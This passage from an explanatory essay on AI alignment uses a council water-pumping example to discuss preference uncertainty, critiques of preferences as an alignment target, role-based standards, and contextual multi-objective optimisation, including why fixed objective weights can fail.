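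The program also asks only about values that it treats as uncertain. If nobody has included the possibility that noise matters, it may assign night pumping a value of £200 with certainty. It then won't ask about that value, because no answer could change what it does. Such a program is still an improvement on one with a fixed objective, but somebody has to give it a wide enough range of possible ends.

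### Are preferences the right thing to look for?

Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) that preferences are the wrong target for alignment. They doubt that people's choices come from a single ranking, even allowing for mistakes, and doubt that a rational person must have one. They also argue that a preference leaves out the reasons behind it. Two residents may both object to night pumping, one because it disturbs their sleep and the other because they think the council broke a promise.

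Some ends may also be impossible to rank precisely. Suppose a woman can't decide between becoming a nurse and becoming a musician. If she valued the two careers exactly equally, an extra £1,000 a year for nursing would lead her to choose it. Often she would still be undecided, even though she prefers nursing with the £1,000 to nursing without it. A machine that assumes a complete ranking will try to estimate a number for how she compares the two careers, but that number may not exist.

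Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems follow standards suited to their social roles, rather than preferences, and that the people affected should agree on those standards. We already judge doctors partly in this way. A good doctor doesn't prescribe whatever the patient asks for, or try to work out the patient's whole ranking of possible lives before treating a cough. Following such standards requires much less of a machine than inferring everything a person wants. But people have to agree on the standards, and those for a water engineer may not specify how many people she may wake to save £200.

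*Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization* (Zhou, Chen and He, 2026) proposes that a system should work out which objectives apply in a given situation before it optimises. Privacy might be a preference in one conversation and an absolute limit in another. The proposed rule for choosing an action depends on the active objectives and constraints, the people affected, the uncertainty, and a procedure for resolving conflicts. The system compares asking a question, refusing, or referring the matter to a person with its other options in the ordinary way.

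A single score can still be used if it ranks actions much as the responsible people would, rarely leads to a broken constraint, and continues to do both in unusual conditions. Tests of computer code often come close to meeting these conditions, but a score for advice to a patient may not.

They also prove that fixed weights can fail however carefully someone chooses them. Suppose the pumping program scores each plan only by its cost and the number of people it wakes. Pumping now costs £100 and wakes 300 people, and waiting until morning costs £300 and wakes nobody. The council wants to wait on an ordinary night, but to pump on a night when firefighters need the water. Each plan's scores are the same on both nights, so with any fixed weights the program will favour the same plan on both and be wrong on one of them.

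The program could choose correctly if it had a third score, for water available to firefighters. Zhou and colleagues accept this and say the hard part is knowing what to include.

The framework makes it easier to see which decisions someone has to make. For the pumping program, someone must decide whether quiet is a limit or a preference, whether the residents' complaints count as much as the council's budget, and when a fire overrides both. The program could learn much of this from the council's past decisions, provided it could tell which of them were mistakes.
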